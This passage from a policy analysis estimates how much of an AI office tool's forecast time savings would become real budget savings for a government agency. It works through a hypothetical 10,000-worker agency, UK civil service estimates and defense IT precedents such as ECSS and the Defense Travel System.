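The defense cases supply only two useful ratios of realized to forecast savings. ECSS delivered none of its forecast benefits. Savings from the travel system's lower agent fees were on course to reach about 40 to 45 percent of their forecast, based on one region and one year. Two ratios, one of them partial, are too few to form a reference class. An analyst can use past projects to correct an AI program's cost and schedule forecasts, but has to build the correction to its savings forecast one step at a time.

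### From forecast hours to a smaller budget

A forecast based on staff time has to pass through several steps before any money leaves a budget. Multiplying the share that survives each step gives the discount:

Net budget saving = value of forecast hours × share of staff using the tool × share of reported time that survives measurement × share turned into a budget saving – costs

A hypothetical agency with 10,000 office workers forecasts that AI will save each of them about 95 hours a year, as much as British civil servants reported saving. At $50 an hour, that time is worth $47.5 million a year. The agency pays $3.6 million a year to license the software for every worker at Microsoft's list price and an assumed $1.4 million for training and support, or $5 million in total.

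| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff using the tool | 17%: GenAI.mil's near-daily users, out of roughly 3 million people with access | 40%: average use of the Defense Travel System in 2005–06, by its program office's count | 90%: assumption, from the optimistic case in the British guidance |
| Reported time that survives measurement | 25%: assumption | 50%: Danish workers reported about half as much time saved as British civil servants | 100%: assumption that users are right |
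| Freed time turned into a budget saving | 0%: the Navy and Air Force planned no staff cuts from the travel system | 17%: share of the British forecast for AI that officials class as cost reductions | 55%: share of the travel system's staff savings that GAO did not find wholly unsupported |

Some of these values have weak support. The 50 percent compares two groups of users who both estimated their own savings, so it substitutes for a measurement nobody has made. In METR's experiment with early 2025 tools, programmers believed they had saved time but had saved none. Those tools are out of date, so the low case uses 25 percent instead of zero. The 17 percent for GenAI.mil could rise quickly because the platform is only a year old.

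The 17 percent for cost reductions is itself a forecast. The UK government estimates that AI could save the civil service £6.3 billion a year, made up of £1.1 billion in cost reductions and £5.2 billion in productivity. Its analysts had an AI model read 200,000 job descriptions and score how far current tools could do or assist with each of 1.5 million tasks. This method estimates what AI could do in principle and does not measure what offices have saved.

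The estimate is also ambitious in scale. The £1.1 billion is 5.3 percent of estimated salary spending, so the full £6.3 billion is about 30 percent. Users reported saving 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of a working day. The estimate may include automating whole processes, which an office assistant does not do, but it is still about five times what users said they saved. Officials also equate the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would make each hour worth £1,000. They may have meant hours per week.

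For the invented agency, the calculation gives these results in a full year:

| $ million a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast value of time saved | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Value after adjusting for use | 8.1 | 19.0 | 42.8 |
| Value after adjusting for measurement | 2.0 | 9.5 | 42.8 |
| Budget saving | 0 | 1.6 | 23.5 |
| Cost of the software | –5.0 | –5.0 | –5.0 |
| **Net effect on the budget** | **–5.0** | **–3.4** | **+18.5** |

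In the middle case, the agency frees time worth nearly twice what it pays for the software, yet its budget goes up. The software may be a good purchase, but an agency that had cut its budget by $47.5 million in advance would face a large shortfall. Buying licenses only for the 4,000 people who use the tool would lower the cost to about $2.8 million, but the budget would still rise by $1.2 million.

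Multiplying the shares assumes they are independent, and they probably aren't. The people who gain most from AI tend to adopt it first, so the 17 percent who use it almost every day may produce much more than 17 percent of the possible benefit. Time savings and staff cuts may also be linked, because a manager is more likely to cut posts when the savings are large and obvious.

### Which step matters most

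Changing one value at a time in the middle case shows where the uncertainty lies. The budget saving starts at $1.6 million a year.

| Value changed | Budget saving at the low value ($ million) | Budget saving at the high value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff using the tool | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Reported time that survives measurement | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Freed time turned into a budget saving | 0 | 5.2 |

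The share of freed time turned into budget savings matters most. Raising it to its high value is the only single change that saves enough to cover the $5 million cost. Its switching value is about 53 percent, meaning the agency would have to turn that much of the freed time into budget cuts to pay for the software. At 55 percent, the most the travel system could have achieved, the agency would barely break even.

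Even if new models doubled the time saved, the middle case would free time worth $19 million a year but save the budget only $3.2 million, still less than the cost. Better AI helps the budget much more when the software takes over a whole job. The UK government gives the example of a chatbot that lets an agency close a call center, and treats such cases as extreme. They may become common as AI agents improve, and the 17 percent figure would then be too low.

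Overruns and delays also reduce net savings. The next table totals costs and savings over five years, without discounting. In the delayed case, the agency pays for the software from the start but savings begin in year three, as happened when defense programs paid for old and new systems at once.

| Net effect over five years ($ million) | As planned | Costs double | Savings two years late | Both |
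|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | +212.5 | +187.5 | +117.5 | +92.5 |
| High case | +92.5 | +67.5 | +45.5 | +20.5 |
| Middle case | –17.0 | –42.0 | –20.2 | –45.2 |
| Low case | –25.0 | –50.0 | –25.0 | –50.0 |

In the high case, a two-year delay halves the net saving, a larger reduction than doubling the cost would cause. In the middle case, a delay does little harm because there is little saving to lose, but doubling the cost more than doubles the loss. Discounting at Britain's rate of 3.5 percent would not change these results much over five years.

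The agency could limit both risks by buying subscriptions in stages. The Air Force had to spend more than $1 billion on ECSS before it could be sure the system would fail, whereas an agency can try an assistant on 500 people for three months and then stop. This is probably the biggest financial advantage AI tools have over ERP systems, but the agency loses it by signing a long contract or connecting the software to all its systems at once.

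A two-year delay alone cuts the original forecast's net saving by 45 percent, even if all the forecast hours saved are real.

### Separate discounts for separate savings

For a budget saving based on freeing small amounts of time across many people, the example supports counting about 3 percent of the forecast, before costs, with a range from zero to about half. The range is wide because it depends mostly on decisions managers have not made yet. If the agency has named which posts it will cut and when, most of the discount disappears, and the remaining question is whether the work still gets done.

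The discount should also be smaller when AI replaces a service that somebody pays for separately. The UK government reports that Citizens Advice Scotland, a charity, cut an annual cost from £500,000 to under £30,000 with an AI system for handling inquiries. But the charity could move advisers from its contact center to its frontline service, so some of the £470,000 may have paid for better service instead of reducing spending. Its payroll would show whether spending on staff fell.

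Neither the defense record nor the IT data supports a percentage discount for cost avoidance, so each claim needs its own evidence. Suppose an employee uses AI to build a scheduling program and reports avoiding a $200,000 contract. The claim is reasonable if the office had already asked for bids and had a strong case for the money. But if nobody would have paid for the program, it is useful to the office without avoiding any cost. Unfounded claims of this kind will become much more common as software gets cheaper, because people will build many programs they would never have paid for. An analyst should count only purchases that someone planned in writing before the AI tool arrived.

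Staff time should get the smallest automatic discount. In the middle case, 20 percent of the forecast hours are real, with a range of about 4 to 90 percent. These figures could be too low because the forecast is based on an AI tool from 2024. An agency can narrow the range cheaply by timing a sample of tasks with and without the software. It should report the result in hours and subtract any hours already counted as a budget saving.

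A single percentage would hide these differences. As a rough illustration, applying the middle values for use and measurement to Britain's £6.3 billion leaves about £1.3 billion a year. About £1 billion of that is staff time and only about £0.2 billion could come out of budgets, so a finance minister who saw only the total might cut spending too far.

A fixed discount would also be easy to get around. If a budget office halved every AI forecast, program offices could double theirs. An agency that had timed its staff's work and identified the posts it would cut would also have its forecast reduced by the same proportion as one that had guessed.
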